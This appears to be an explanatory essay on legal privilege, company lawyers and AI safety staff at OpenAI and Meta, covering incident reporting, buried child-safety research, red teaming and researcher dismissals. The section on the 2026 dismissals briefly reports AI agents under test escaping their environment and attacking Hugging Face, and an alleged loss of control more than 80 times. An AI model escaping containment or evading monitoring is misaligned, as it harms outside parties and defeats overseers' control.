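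The Canadian position is harder to establish. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, has said that the law has not kept pace with AI, and has asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code. This suggests that she considers the current law inadequate, but does not show that Canadian law imposed no duty on OpenAI. The province's privacy commissioner is also investigating, and OpenAI has gone to court to challenge an order to produce documents, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). That investigation concerns the use of personal data in ChatGPT's answers. (Duties to report AI incidents to regulators are a separate matter.)

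### Legal advice and a lawyer's preference

If investigators believed in good faith that a user was dangerous, US law probably let OpenAI either report the user or stay silent. A lawyer who recommended silence was therefore making a judgment about policy and risk. Lawyers may give such advice, since Rule 2.1 lets them raise moral and social considerations, and a company would be foolish to stop them from mentioning privacy. But a lawyer has no more authority than an experienced investigator, and may know less, about whether a frightening conversation justifies a police visit.

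OpenAI now says it would report the same account, but it has not pointed to any change in the law that would explain its new position. The earlier decision was therefore probably a choice about how much risk to accept, whoever made it.

The lawyers reportedly agreed with Altman, which is another reason to separate legal advice from policy. Investigators who hear the chief executive's preference from the legal department may mistake it for a legal limit. The lawyers may have reached the same view on their own, since lawyers often care about privacy.

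OpenAI had good reasons to be cautious about reporting users. The company has said that too many reports could cause harm, particularly distress to a young person and their family when the police show up unannounced, according to Mint. If OpenAI referred 300 users a year and six of them were really planning an attack, the police would investigate 294 people who were not. Users might also stop confiding in ChatGPT if they thought an employee could call the police. In 2025 OpenAI gave the "uniquely private nature of ChatGPT interactions" as its reason for not referring cases of self-harm to the police, according to TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’*.

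A report might not have saved anyone in Tumbler Ridge. Police had previously dealt with Van Rootselaar and removed firearms from her home, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI sued over failure to report threat before deadly B.C. shooting* (2026). Officers who already knew about the guns might have taken a warning from OpenAI seriously, but their earlier involvement had not prevented the attack.

The investigators argue that a threshold of imminent danger misses people who plan slowly. But safety reviewers may not always favour stronger action. In another lawsuit, a woman alleges that OpenAI's human safety team restored the account of a man who was stalking her, a day after the company had deactivated it for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity. His conversations named people he was targeting, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*. If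 this is true, the reviewers underestimated the danger, and a lawyer of their own would probably not have corrected the mistake.

### What separate counsel could have changed

There is no public evidence that OpenAI's legal department told the investigators in June 2025 that the Stored Communications Act prohibited a report. If it did, a separate lawyer for the investigators could have argued that their own assessment met the good-faith test and suggested going through the FBI, which might have changed the outcome.

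According to the reported facts, management applied the company's own threshold for reporting users to the police and found that the case did not meet it. An independent lawyer could have told the investigators that the company was free to use a lower threshold, and warned that a court might one day hold it liable for not reporting. Management could have accepted this advice and still decided not to call the police. The investigators lacked the authority to make the call themselves, and a lawyer could not have given it to them. The lawyer might even have agreed with management that the threat was too vague.

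Separate counsel would probably not have changed the decision, but could have made it clearer that not reporting was a choice. An investigator who hears that "legal says no" is likely to give up. If she hears instead that the lawyers would prefer not to report, she can ask who makes the final choice and take the case to that person.

OpenAI could get most of this benefit from its existing lawyers by asking them to separate, in writing, what the law allows or requires from what they recommend. For example, a lawyer might write, "We may report this user if we believe in good faith that someone is in danger. Nothing I know of requires us to. I would not report, because the threat is vague and a police visit could harm the family." The investigators would need a lawyer to assess the first two sentences, but they could challenge the third themselves.

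The company would still have to name an executive who makes the final decision and give investigators a way to appeal it. An emergency may leave only hours, so a board committee could not hear every appeal. A senior person outside the legal and public relations teams could decide urgent cases, and the board could later review a sample of cases in which the company overruled its investigators.

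## Meta's lawyers and its research on child safety

The dispute at OpenAI was about what to do after investigators had read the conversations that worried them. Several researchers at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, say that company lawyers intervened at an earlier stage, by limiting what they could study and write down. These researchers studied harm to children on social media and in virtual reality (VR), not AI models. But an AI safety team does a similar job, since it looks for harm in its own company's products and an opponent may use its results in court.

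### What the researchers allege

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed Meta's internal research on Instagram's effects on teenagers. According to AFP's *Former Meta researchers testify company buried child safety studies* (2025), six researchers allege that after Congress began asking questions, Meta used lawyers to screen, edit and sometimes veto sensitive safety studies. They say the legal team wanted "plausible deniability" about the effects of VR on young users.

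Two former Meta researchers, Cayce Savage and Jason Sattizahn, testified before a US Senate subcommittee on 9 September 2025. In *Statement of Cayce Savage* (2025), Savage, who had led research on youth safety in VR, wrote that Meta gave her a "legal counterpart" who told her what she could research and checked that her reports would not create "risk" if they became public. She says the company told her not to investigate what kinds of harm children were experiencing, and made her feel that she would risk her job by pressing the matter. She also says the review became stricter over time, and doubts that she could have published her early 2022 reports a year later.

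Sattizahn recalled an order to erase evidence about the solicitation of children in Germany, according to WCPO's *Whistleblowers say Meta hid harms to children on its virtual reality platforms*. It is unclear whether a lawyer or a manager gave the order. A letter from senators to Meta, published by Senator Blackburn's office, cites another example from the whistleblowers' documents, in which researchers surveying teenagers could not ask questions that might lead the teenagers to talk about dieting or body image.

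Savage also suggested why a company might prefer not to know about underage users, saying that Meta would have had to remove them if it had acknowledged them. The US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act restricts the collection of data from children under 13, and a service meant for a general audience takes on duties when it knows that a user is that young. Under a law like this, a study that counts the children on a service can create legal duties, so a lawyer who wants to limit the company's liability has a reason to oppose the study, even though a safety researcher can't do her job without it. The same conflict could arise under any law that requires an AI developer to act on dangers it knows about.

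After a court ruled against it in October 2025, Meta said that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*. That statement contradicts Sattizahn, but it does not address most of Savage's complaint, which is about studies that she says Meta never let her carry out.

### The slides for the head of Instagram

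The best-documented instruction from a Meta lawyer came to light at a trial in Oakland, California, in August 2026, where several states accused Meta of hiding the dangers of its platforms. In July 2023, Instagram staff prepared a presentation on teen safety for executives, including Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram. The slides showed that teenagers made up a disproportionately large share of the audience for content about suicide, self-injury and eating disorders. Meta also considered some material unfit to recommend to teenagers, but they saw it at 1.5 times the adult rate.

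A company lawyer told staff to remove these figures to "limit" Mosseri's "exposure to this information", according to Engadget's *Adam Mosseri says it's 'news to me'*. Michigan Public's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta* (2026) instead describes the concern as his "litigation exposure". The two accounts are compatible because an executive who has not seen a damaging figure has less to explain in court. The messages also mentioned avoiding "more facebook files", according to Daily Journal's *Instagram chief pressed on efforts to limit 'exposure' to teen safety concerns* (2026). The Facebook Files was the newspaper series that grew out of Haugen's disclosures.

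Mosseri testified that he knew nothing about the instruction. He understood that lawyers review material with legal implications to make sure it is accurate. Francesco Fogu, Instagram's director of product design, said he was surprised, because nobody had ever told him to "hide data from leadership". But he said he was allowed to give the leaders the figures orally, and that the slides linked to reports containing them. Questioned by Meta's lawyer, he said the presentation had prompted Instagram to create its special accounts for teenagers.

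Fogu's evidence helps Meta considerably, because the lawyer did not stop the executives from learning the figures and the company acted on the presentation. Mosseri's explanation is less convincing, because a lawyer who thought a figure was wrong would have asked for a correction and would hardly have let Fogu say it aloud. The lawyer seems to have objected to a written record showing that Mosseri had received the figures. A safety team needs such a record to prove later that it warned the people in charge.

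The jury never gave a verdict. On 26 August Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and add child-safety measures to settle claims by 47 states (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*).

### How the crime-fraud exception works

Meta had tried to keep messages like these out of court by claiming attorney-client privilege. The company holds that privilege, so the researchers could not waive it. But a court can set it aside under the crime-fraud exception, which removes protection from communications that a client uses to commit a crime or fraud. Privilege exists partly so that lawyers can talk clients out of breaking the law, and that reason for secrecy disappears when the client wants the lawyer's help in breaking it.

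A court usually works through the exception in this order:

1. The company shows that privilege would ordinarily cover the communication.
2. The opponent gives the judge some reason to suspect that the client misused the lawyer's advice. The judge may then read the documents in private.
3. The opponent must show that the client consulted the lawyer for help with a crime or fraud, and that the client misused the advice.
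4. If the opponent succeeds, the company has to hand over those communications. Its other legal advice stays privileged.

Courts differ on how much proof the third step requires. The local standard is probable cause, which means enough evidence for a reasonable and prudent person to believe that the communication furthered a crime or fraud, according to Judge Yvonne Williams's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege* (2025) in the Superior Court of the District of Columbia. Some other courts require the opponent to show that this is more likely than not, according to the *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), which the business groups U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice filed in support of Meta. The District of Columbia also extends the exception to other misconduct that is fundamentally at odds with a fair legal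 process.

The exception depends on what the client intended. Suppose a regulator demands an AI company's test results, and an executive asks a lawyer how to explain the worst of them. Privilege covers that conversation. Privilege would not cover it if he asked how to get rid of those results before the regulator saw them, and then did so. The exception can also apply when a client misuses advice that the lawyer gave in good faith.

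### The ruling in the District of Columbia

The District of Columbia sued Meta in October 2023 under the District's consumer protection law. Meta handed over four documents during the case and later demanded them back as privileged. They were messages from between November 2022 and July 2023 in which Meta researchers repeated what lawyers had told them. Other plaintiffs were already suing Meta over teenagers' mental health when the researchers wrote them.

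In the first two documents, researchers relayed advice to remove the parts of a study that showed Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, because government investigators could use them. The third described lawyers' efforts to block or redesign mental health research because of the litigation risk. The fourth concerned a presentation to executives about teenagers' exposure to harmful content. This was very probably the July 2023 presentation to Mosseri, since the subject, audience and month all match.

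The District's lawyers, who had read the documents before Meta took them back, recalled that the advice in the first two came from Meta's outside counsel. If they were right, a separate firm gave the same kind of advice that the researchers attribute to the legal department. A firm hired to defend a company has the same client as the general counsel and much the same reason to worry about a damaging study.

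Williams rejected two of the District's arguments that Meta had waived privilege. Meta had described the documents poorly in its list of privileged material, but she did not treat that as a waiver. She also found that Meta had not waived privilege when an executive publicly denied burying research or when researchers answered general questions about lawyers under oath, because none of them had disclosed specific legal advice.

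On 23 October 2025 she applied the crime-fraud exception, finding probable cause to believe that Meta had sought and followed its lawyers' advice to "obfuscate its potential liability" in the other litigation. She pointed out that the lawyers had told researchers to "remove", "block" and "limit" their research, and ordered Meta to produce the documents within seven days.

Williams found only probable cause that Meta had committed a crime, fraud or other misconduct on its lawyers' advice, and stated in a footnote that she had not decided whether it actually had. She also made no finding that anyone had destroyed evidence, and the lack of such a finding became the main objection to her ruling.

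Meta asked Williams to reconsider, and she refused in January 2026, saying that the company could not use "sleight of hand" to recharacterise the messages (Curley's *Meta Can't Revisit Order Blocking Clawback Of Attorney Docs* (2026)). According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice, she added a second reason, that the messages, if true, were direct evidence of consumer fraud. Meta then asked the District of Columbia Court of Appeals for a writ of mandamus, an order that corrects a lower court before the case is over. The appeal court refused on 16 July 2026, saying that it could step in only if the record "clearly and indisputably foreclosed" the conclusion that Meta had used the advice to further a fraud (MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026)). The refusal left Williams's order in place without deciding that she was right.

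### California courts and the same documents

In January 2026 a federal magistrate judge in California considered the same four documents and refused to apply the exception. *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged* (Berman, 2026) gives a detailed account of the reasoning. The judge agreed that privilege does not protect advice to destroy evidence or alter it irreversibly (spoliation), but found no spoliation at Meta. Staff had discussed changing the proposal for MYST, a study of teenagers, but apparently did not make the changes. They did edit the slide deck on a lawyer's advice. In every case, though, Meta said it still had the earlier versions, so its opponents could compare them. The judge ordered Meta to produce those versions and warned that the ruling would lose its basis if they turned out not to exist.

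A California state court ruled similarly three days later. It held that privilege covers a lawyer's advice about the direction of future research, how to characterise it and whether to publish it, as long as nobody destroys the evidence or conceals it in litigation. An opponent can still tell the jury that the company changed a study or didn't publish it, but cannot use the lawyer's advice to explain why.

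The California approach seems better for deciding whether someone tampered with evidence. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice represent companies that benefit from a wide privilege, but they have a fair point that almost any advice about legal risk could make a lawsuit harder to prove. Companies edit drafts constantly, and Williams's idea of "obfuscating" liability would be hard to apply to ordinary legal review. For example, a lawyer might reasonably ask a researcher to delete "this is negligence" from a report because the researcher isn't qualified to reach that legal conclusion.

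However, comparing drafts cannot reveal that a lawyer stopped a study before it began, which is what Savage alleges. The same could happen to an AI safety team if a lawyer advised it against testing whether a model helps people plan attacks. The team would have no result to preserve, and the advice would probably remain secret in the California state court.

### When a lawyer's edits are business advice

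A company can also lose a claim of privilege without any fraud if its lawyer was giving business advice rather than legal advice. The states wanted Sattizahn to testify at the Oakland trial that in-house lawyers had pushed him to change his findings. Meta tried to exclude all of his conversations with the lawyers. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused on 21 August 2026, saying, "Lawyers who give business advice cannot shield business advice even when it involves risk" (Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026)).

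Federal courts in California decide whether a communication is privileged by looking at its primary purpose. Gonzalez Rogers thought a lawyer who comments on ongoing research is mainly giving business advice. She still planned to review each conversation separately. She ruled that one exhibit was privileged because it consisted entirely of a lawyer's legal opinion. She also doubted that Sattizahn's work on VR was relevant to a case about social media.

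Gonzalez Rogers said that even when privilege covers a lawyer's instruction, the research itself may not be secret. She imagined a researcher who writes a report called "A" and a lawyer who has it changed to "A1". The lawyer's words might remain confidential, but the researcher could tell the jury what was in "A", unless it concerned something legal.

This matters more to AI safety teams than the crime-fraud exception, because fraud is rare and lawyers comment on drafts all the time. A lawyer in California who edits a safety report cannot assume that a federal court will keep the edits secret. California's state courts apply a different standard, and the judge in the Los Angeles cases had restricted Sattizahn's testimony. A safety team therefore can't know in advance which rule will apply to its exchanges with the legal department.

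Companies may also claim privilege too broadly. In September 2026 a federal judge in California ordered Meta to review its privilege claims on 300 documents again, according to Law360's *Meta Celebrates 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege, Judge Told*. The plaintiffs' lawyers had complained of a "culture of privilege abuse" and pointed to Instagram hats embroidered with "a/c priv", short for attorney-client privilege. The hats may only have been a joke, but the order suggests that the judge had doubts about Meta's claims.

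### Testing AI systems under privilege

Red teaming is deliberately trying to make a system fail, for example by writing prompts that trick a chatbot into giving dangerous instructions. Done properly, it leaves a long written record of attacks, failures and proposed fixes. Someone suing the company could use that record to show that the company knew about a flaw and did too little. *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems*, by Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke, explains how companies can reduce this risk by having lawyers direct the tests.

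Under their approach, outside counsel hires the testers and directs their work. The contract states that the purpose is to help the lawyer give legal advice, and the report connects each finding to a legal question. To advise on discrimination law, for example, a lawyer might ask testers whether a hiring system treats applicants differently by race. Privilege would probably cover that work, although no court had ruled on red teaming when they wrote. Privilege is much less likely to cover general tests of how well a model performs, and copying a lawyer into the emails would not help.

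Eichen and colleagues base their model on litigation over a data breach at the retailer Target. Target ran one investigation for business purposes and another, under outside counsel, for legal advice. The court treated the second as privileged because the company had kept the two apart. An AI company could do the same with separate teams and vendors.

Most of an AI safety team's work would probably count as business rather than legal work. If company policy requires a test before every release, the test's main purpose is to decide whether to release the model, and the company would presumably run it even if it expected no lawsuits. Gonzalez Rogers's view of ongoing research supports this conclusion.

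Where privilege does apply, testers write for a lawyer, so they may give little space to a dangerous failure that breaks no particular law. Eichen and colleagues recommend sharing the findings only with employees whose jobs involve the legal risks identified, and keeping that group as small as possible. As a result, an engineer building the next model might never hear about a weakness that colleagues have already found.

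Sharing the results outside the company is harder still. A company can waive privilege by showing a privileged report to a regulator, or to an outside evaluator who has no common legal interest with it. The waiver may extend to related documents, especially if the company publishes a reassuring summary and withholds the details, because a court may decide that fairness requires disclosing the rest. Eichen and colleagues therefore say the safest course is to disclose nothing, or as little as possible. That advice is sensible for limiting liability, but it would prevent a safety team from publishing enough detail for outsiders to check its work.

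Opposing lawyers can still question employees about the underlying facts, even facts the employees learned only from a privileged report. But the lawyers have to know what to ask, which is difficult if only six people have seen the report.

### Candid testing and control of the evidence

The best argument for privileged testing is that some companies would otherwise test less, or avoid writing down what they found. If a company is afraid to ask whether its chatbot encourages self-harm, a confidential test that leads to a fix is much better than no test. Lawyers can also make a report more accurate as well as less risky. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice give the example of a document that presents one employee's speculation as the company's conclusion, which a lawyer could correct.

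The drawback is that the legal department gains control over evidence that other people need. It can choose the questions, decide who reads the answers and object to publication, and it usually aims to limit liability. In the Instagram case, figures that the product team wanted executives to see were removed because the lawyer was concerned about litigation. When questioned by a lawyer for Colorado, Mosseri agreed that a product designer was better qualified than a lawyer to know which data to show him.

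Running two tracks solves this problem only if the ordinary track remains complete. A company might move its most alarming tests to the privileged track and leave the safety team with harmless ones. To prevent that, the company could let the safety team run any test the team considers necessary for a release decision, and use privileged testing only for additional legal questions. The company would give up some protection in court, but its decision-makers would not depend on lawyers to learn what its models can do.

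### What separate counsel could change at Meta

Separate counsel would have been most useful to a researcher who was ordered to delete something. A company usually has to preserve relevant evidence once it expects a lawsuit, and a California lawyer is not allowed to advise a client to destroy or unlawfully alter it. A lawyer who did not answer to Meta's general counsel could have told the researcher whether a recording had to be kept, and could have raised the matter with the board if a manager insisted on deleting it.

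Separate counsel could also have asked why a lawyer wanted an edit. If the slides for Mosseri contained an error or a careless legal conclusion, the researchers could have fixed it. If the figures were accurate and the lawyer merely preferred that Mosseri not receive them in writing, separate counsel could have told the researchers that no law required them to remove the figures, which would have strengthened their case for keeping them.

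But Meta owned the research, so it could decide which studies to fund and, subject to any legal duty to disclose, which to publish. A separate lawyer could not have authorised the study that Savage wanted to do. If the company was that lawyer's client, management could also have kept the advice from the public. Even if separate counsel had directed privileged tests, sharing the results would still have risked waiving the privilege.

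Rules about research would address some of the problems the researchers describe better than another lawyer would. A company could require its lawyers to comment on safety reports in writing rather than edit them, and could keep every draft. The head of research could decide which findings go to executives. The company could also give the board a list of the safety studies that a lawyer or manager refused, with the reason for each refusal. This is an inference from the Meta dispute, and no court has ordered anything like it. The list would reveal studies that were never done, which comparing drafts cannot do. Plaintiffs would certainly ask for it, and many company lawyers would advise against creating it, so the board would probably have to insist.

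## Personal legal advice for OpenAI's safety staff, 2024 to 2026

The Meta researchers disagreed with company lawyers about their research. Safety staff at OpenAI have also needed personal legal advice, for example on whether to sign an exit agreement when their shares were at stake, or what they could tell an outside evaluator without losing their jobs. OpenAI's lawyers could not give them that advice, because OpenAI was the other party in these matters.

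### The 2024 exit agreements

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement that barred them from ever criticising the company and from revealing that the agreement existed. Employees who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company that they had already earned.

According to Piper, OpenAI gave some departing employees seven days to sign and resisted when they asked for more time to see a lawyer. California law requires employers offering this kind of separation agreement to tell employees they may consult a lawyer and to give them at least five business days to do so. Seven days can satisfy that minimum, but it is very little time to find an employment lawyer who also understands shares in a private company, especially for someone who has just lost access to their work email and colleagues.

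Piper also described a former employee who refused the first version and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped saying it could cancel his equity and instead said it could prevent him from selling it. Employees of a private company can usually sell their shares only when the company organises a sale, so the new threat was nearly as serious as the old one. The lawyer seems to have improved his position but not fully protected him.

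Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left in April 2024, refused to sign. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), this put nearly $2 million of his vested equity at risk. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reported at the time that he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI, and that he gave up the equity so he could criticise the company.

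OpenAI retreated within days of Piper's first article. Altman said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. OpenAI then dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former employees from it, unless the company had also promised not to disparage them.

Sayidali and colleagues attribute OpenAI's retreat to media coverage and think the law offered Kokotajlo little protection. That seems right. A lawyer could have told him that a court might stop OpenAI from canceling equity he had already earned, but he would have had to risk losing that equity to find out.

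Lawrence Lessig, a law professor at Harvard, represented a group of current and former OpenAI employees for free in 2024. In June of that year, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which said that broad confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing concerns. Lessig's clients could discuss public statements with him without OpenAI hearing of it. But few employees can expect a well-known professor to take their case for free, and finding one within seven days would have been hard.

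### Three dismissals in 2026

By 1 October 2026, when Common Dreams published *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*, OpenAI had dismissed the safety researchers Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate a July incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had allowed METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to conduct a limited inquiry, and had made Korbak the technical contact for it. METR brought in Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at another nonprofit, Redwood Research, to help read the logs.

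Balesni was also trying to get AI companies to agree to keep their models' chain of thought readable. A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, and researchers use it to check what the model is trying to do. On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model used a technique that revealed less of its reasoning, and OpenAI opened an investigation into the leak.

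According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report, OpenAI's security team then suspected the three of leaking to Greenblatt and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The team found that some of them had sent him disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. A week later, the company called all three to meetings at the same hour and fired them. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information.

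Each researcher reports being given a different reason. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He says it didn't specify what he had done or when, and put nothing in writing. He points out that talking to METR was his job, and believes OpenAI dismissed him for warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni says the company told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He had shared his proposal on chain of thought with Greenblatt, but says OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it and that he had removed company secrets.

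Wang says OpenAI's only reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. The company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that Wang had asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but the department failed to. When she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she told the executive within minutes.

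OpenAI's research leaders responded on 9 October in a statement that Financial Express printed in full. They said that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described. They denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, the company also said that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's access to the inbox itself, so it is unclear what it objected to in her case.

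The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* observes that a company that had retaliated against its staff would have strong reasons to deny it. So would an employee who had leaked a secret. The different explanations don't prove a pretext, because one investigation can turn up different violations by different people. OpenAI may also have evidence that it can't publish without revealing the secrets it wants to protect, but it could still have told each researcher privately, in writing, which information they had mishandled. All three say they never received such an explanation.

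The disappearing messages made it harder for both sides to prove anything. Korbak calls the setting a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. But OpenAI's policy on raising concerns, revised in January, already listed using unapproved communication channels as an example of misconduct, along with failing to keep records under a legal hold, an order to preserve evidence for a lawsuit or investigation. The Hugging Face attack was always likely to lead to litigation, so a lawyer would probably have warned anyone working on it to keep every message.

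### What personal counsel could have done for the three

It is unclear whether any of the three had a lawyer when OpenAI asked for their phones. An employee in that position has to work out quickly whether she can refuse and what happens if she does. California employers generally may not ask employees for access to their personal accounts and messages, but they may request material they reasonably believe to be relevant to an investigation of misconduct. A personal lawyer could have explained that exception and perhaps offered the security team the messages to Greenblatt instead of an unlocked phone. The employee would also have wanted to know that the company might still dismiss her if she negotiated this way.

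A lawyer could also have asked OpenAI for its reasons in writing before anyone made public statements. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024, says the company told him explicitly which action he was fired for, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi. A dismissed employee needs an explanation like that to know which messages matter, gather evidence to answer it, and judge whether she has a case.

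Personal counsel would have been much less useful to Korbak during the METR investigation. He needed to know whether he could use Signal, which findings he could discuss with Greenblatt, and who could approve an exception. OpenAI made those rules, so only OpenAI could answer. Korbak and colleagues wrote in their letter that the company was developing its policies on the investigation as it went along. If so, an outside lawyer might not have found the answers even after reading every written policy.

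This is why the three asked OpenAI for clear rules, though they did not ask for lawyers. They wrote to its Safety and Security Committee (SSC), Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council, urging the company to set out how employees may work with external safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are." They also asked it to honour Altman's promise to give outside evaluators access like that of employees, and to keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring.

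A usable rule would tell a researcher which outside people she may speak to, on what channel, and which subjects she must leave out. Anthropic came close to this in an agreement with METR announced that autumn. The company gave METR staff access to its offices and internal tools, and told employees to share information with them except in certain categories, such as model architectures. An Anthropic researcher may still be unsure whether a particular fact reveals an architecture, but she knows the subject is off limits and could ask the company's lawyer about borderline cases.

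### Events up to December 2026

OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that on 29 October twenty Democrats in the US House of Representatives asked Altman what the three had shared, with whom, and why he considered it grounds for dismissal. The representatives also asked him to answer by 13 November and to promise not to dismiss staff who share safety information. No reply appears to be public, and none of the three appears to have sued.

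On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, whose staff will work inside the company as "embedded assessors". According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the assessors will have access to materials including source code, training data and unreleased models, and will be able to talk to the researchers responsible for the work.

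Apollo's terms contain the kind of rule the three had asked for, but it is more restrictive than they wanted. OpenAI approves a list of employees whom the assessors may talk to, and the assessors may ask to speak to more people. If anyone not on the list approaches them, Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Korbak said the arrangement showed that Altman's promise of employee-like access had been "an awkward overpromise". OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

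According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The restriction protects the public from rumours as well as protecting OpenAI. But an employee who is not on the approved list should not expect an assessor to keep what she says from the company, as her own lawyer must, because the assessor has a duty to involve OpenAI.

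She probably needed a lawyer more after California sued OpenAI that same week over the Hugging Face attack. In the state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the Attorney General alleges that the company misled the public about its safeguards and obstructed his investigation, and that it admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Safety staff who studied those incidents may become witnesses. California law lets them report dangers to the Attorney General, so an employee who calls his office with a concern may now be giving evidence to her employer's opponent. She is entitled to do that, but she would be wise to talk to her own lawyer first.

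### OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy

Nine months before the dismissals, OpenAI had published the procedure its staff are supposed to follow, the Raising Concerns Policy, dated 12 January (OpenAI, 2026). The policy treats misconduct and AI safety concerns differently. Misconduct is a breach of law or company policy, or a health and safety risk at work. An AI safety concern is any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, other people or society.

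An OpenAI employee can report misconduct to her manager, the legal department, human resources, the company's security investigators or the Compliance team, among others. OpenAI encourages staff to raise safety concerns in ordinary business discussions, such as those before a launch. If that doesn't work, or they are uncomfortable doing so, they can go to Compliance directly or through its Integrity Line, which accepts anonymous reports.

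Compliance then reviews the safety concern with experts on the subject. It may conclude that the right people are already making the decision with enough information, and leave it with them. Or it may escalate the concern to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the SSC, "as appropriate". So Compliance decides whether the matter reaches the board committee, and the policy gives the employee no right to appeal that choice. The policy also doesn't make clear whether Compliance answers to the general counsel. If it does, a safety researcher who disagrees with the legal department may have her complaint handled by people in the same chain of command.

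Under OpenAI's policy, an employee who reports misconduct gets more from the company than one who raises a safety concern. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days, checks for conflicts of interest before assigning it, investigates the facts and normally updates the employee within 30 days. OpenAI sets no such deadlines for safety concerns and expressly declines to call their review a formal investigation. Its reason is that safety questions are often disagreements about judgment, where nobody has done anything wrong. That is fair for many of them, such as a dispute over whether one more test would be worth the delay.

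Other cases fit both categories. OpenAI lists failure to comply with its Preparedness Framework, its policy for testing and controlling dangerous capabilities, as an example of a safety concern. It lists intentional violations of its AI safety policies as misconduct. Suppose a researcher finds that a product team released a model without a test that the framework requires. If she reports a gap in testing, Compliance will review whether the right people made the decision. If she reports that the team skipped the test on purpose, the company should investigate. She may not know what the team intended, and a lawyer could show her how to describe the facts so that both procedures apply.

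In the policy's main procedures, OpenAI doesn't tell employees that they may consult their own lawyer, offer to pay for one or name an organisation that could help. It directs employees with questions to Compliance. They may still report to government agencies and Congress without telling the company first, which is an important protection, but the list of outside authorities doesn't include personal lawyers, outside evaluators or journalists. Leaving lawyers out doesn't forbid employees from talking to one, though an anxious employee could read it that way. OpenAI could remove the doubt by adding one sentence.

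In the notice accompanying the policy, OpenAI (2026) distinguished between raising concerns and revealing trade secrets. Confidentiality agreements still prohibit current and former employees from revealing trade secrets unless the law protects the disclosure, so the policy would have given the three researchers little help. OpenAI accused them of mishandling information, and METR is not a government agency.

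### What an employee may show her own lawyer

An employee can usually get useful advice without showing a lawyer any technical secrets. She can bring her employment contract, her equity agreement and the messages about her dismissal, and describe the dispute in general terms. A statement such as "My manager told me to stop sending test results to an evaluator" is enough for a lawyer to start work. She can also describe an internal interview by company counsel, because the confidentiality instruction in the standard Upjohn warning makes an exception for the employee's own lawyer.

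A lawyer sometimes needs to see evidence that contains trade secrets. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 (18 U.S.C. § 1833(b)), a person is not liable under federal or state trade-secret law for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a lawyer or government official solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. If she sues her employer for retaliating against such a report, she may also give her lawyer the trade secret for use in the case, provided that she files any document containing it under seal.

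An employer must mention this immunity in its confidentiality agreements with staff, or refer them to a policy that explains it. If it does neither, it cannot recover punitive damages or legal fees from an employee it sues under the Act, and the employee still has the immunity.
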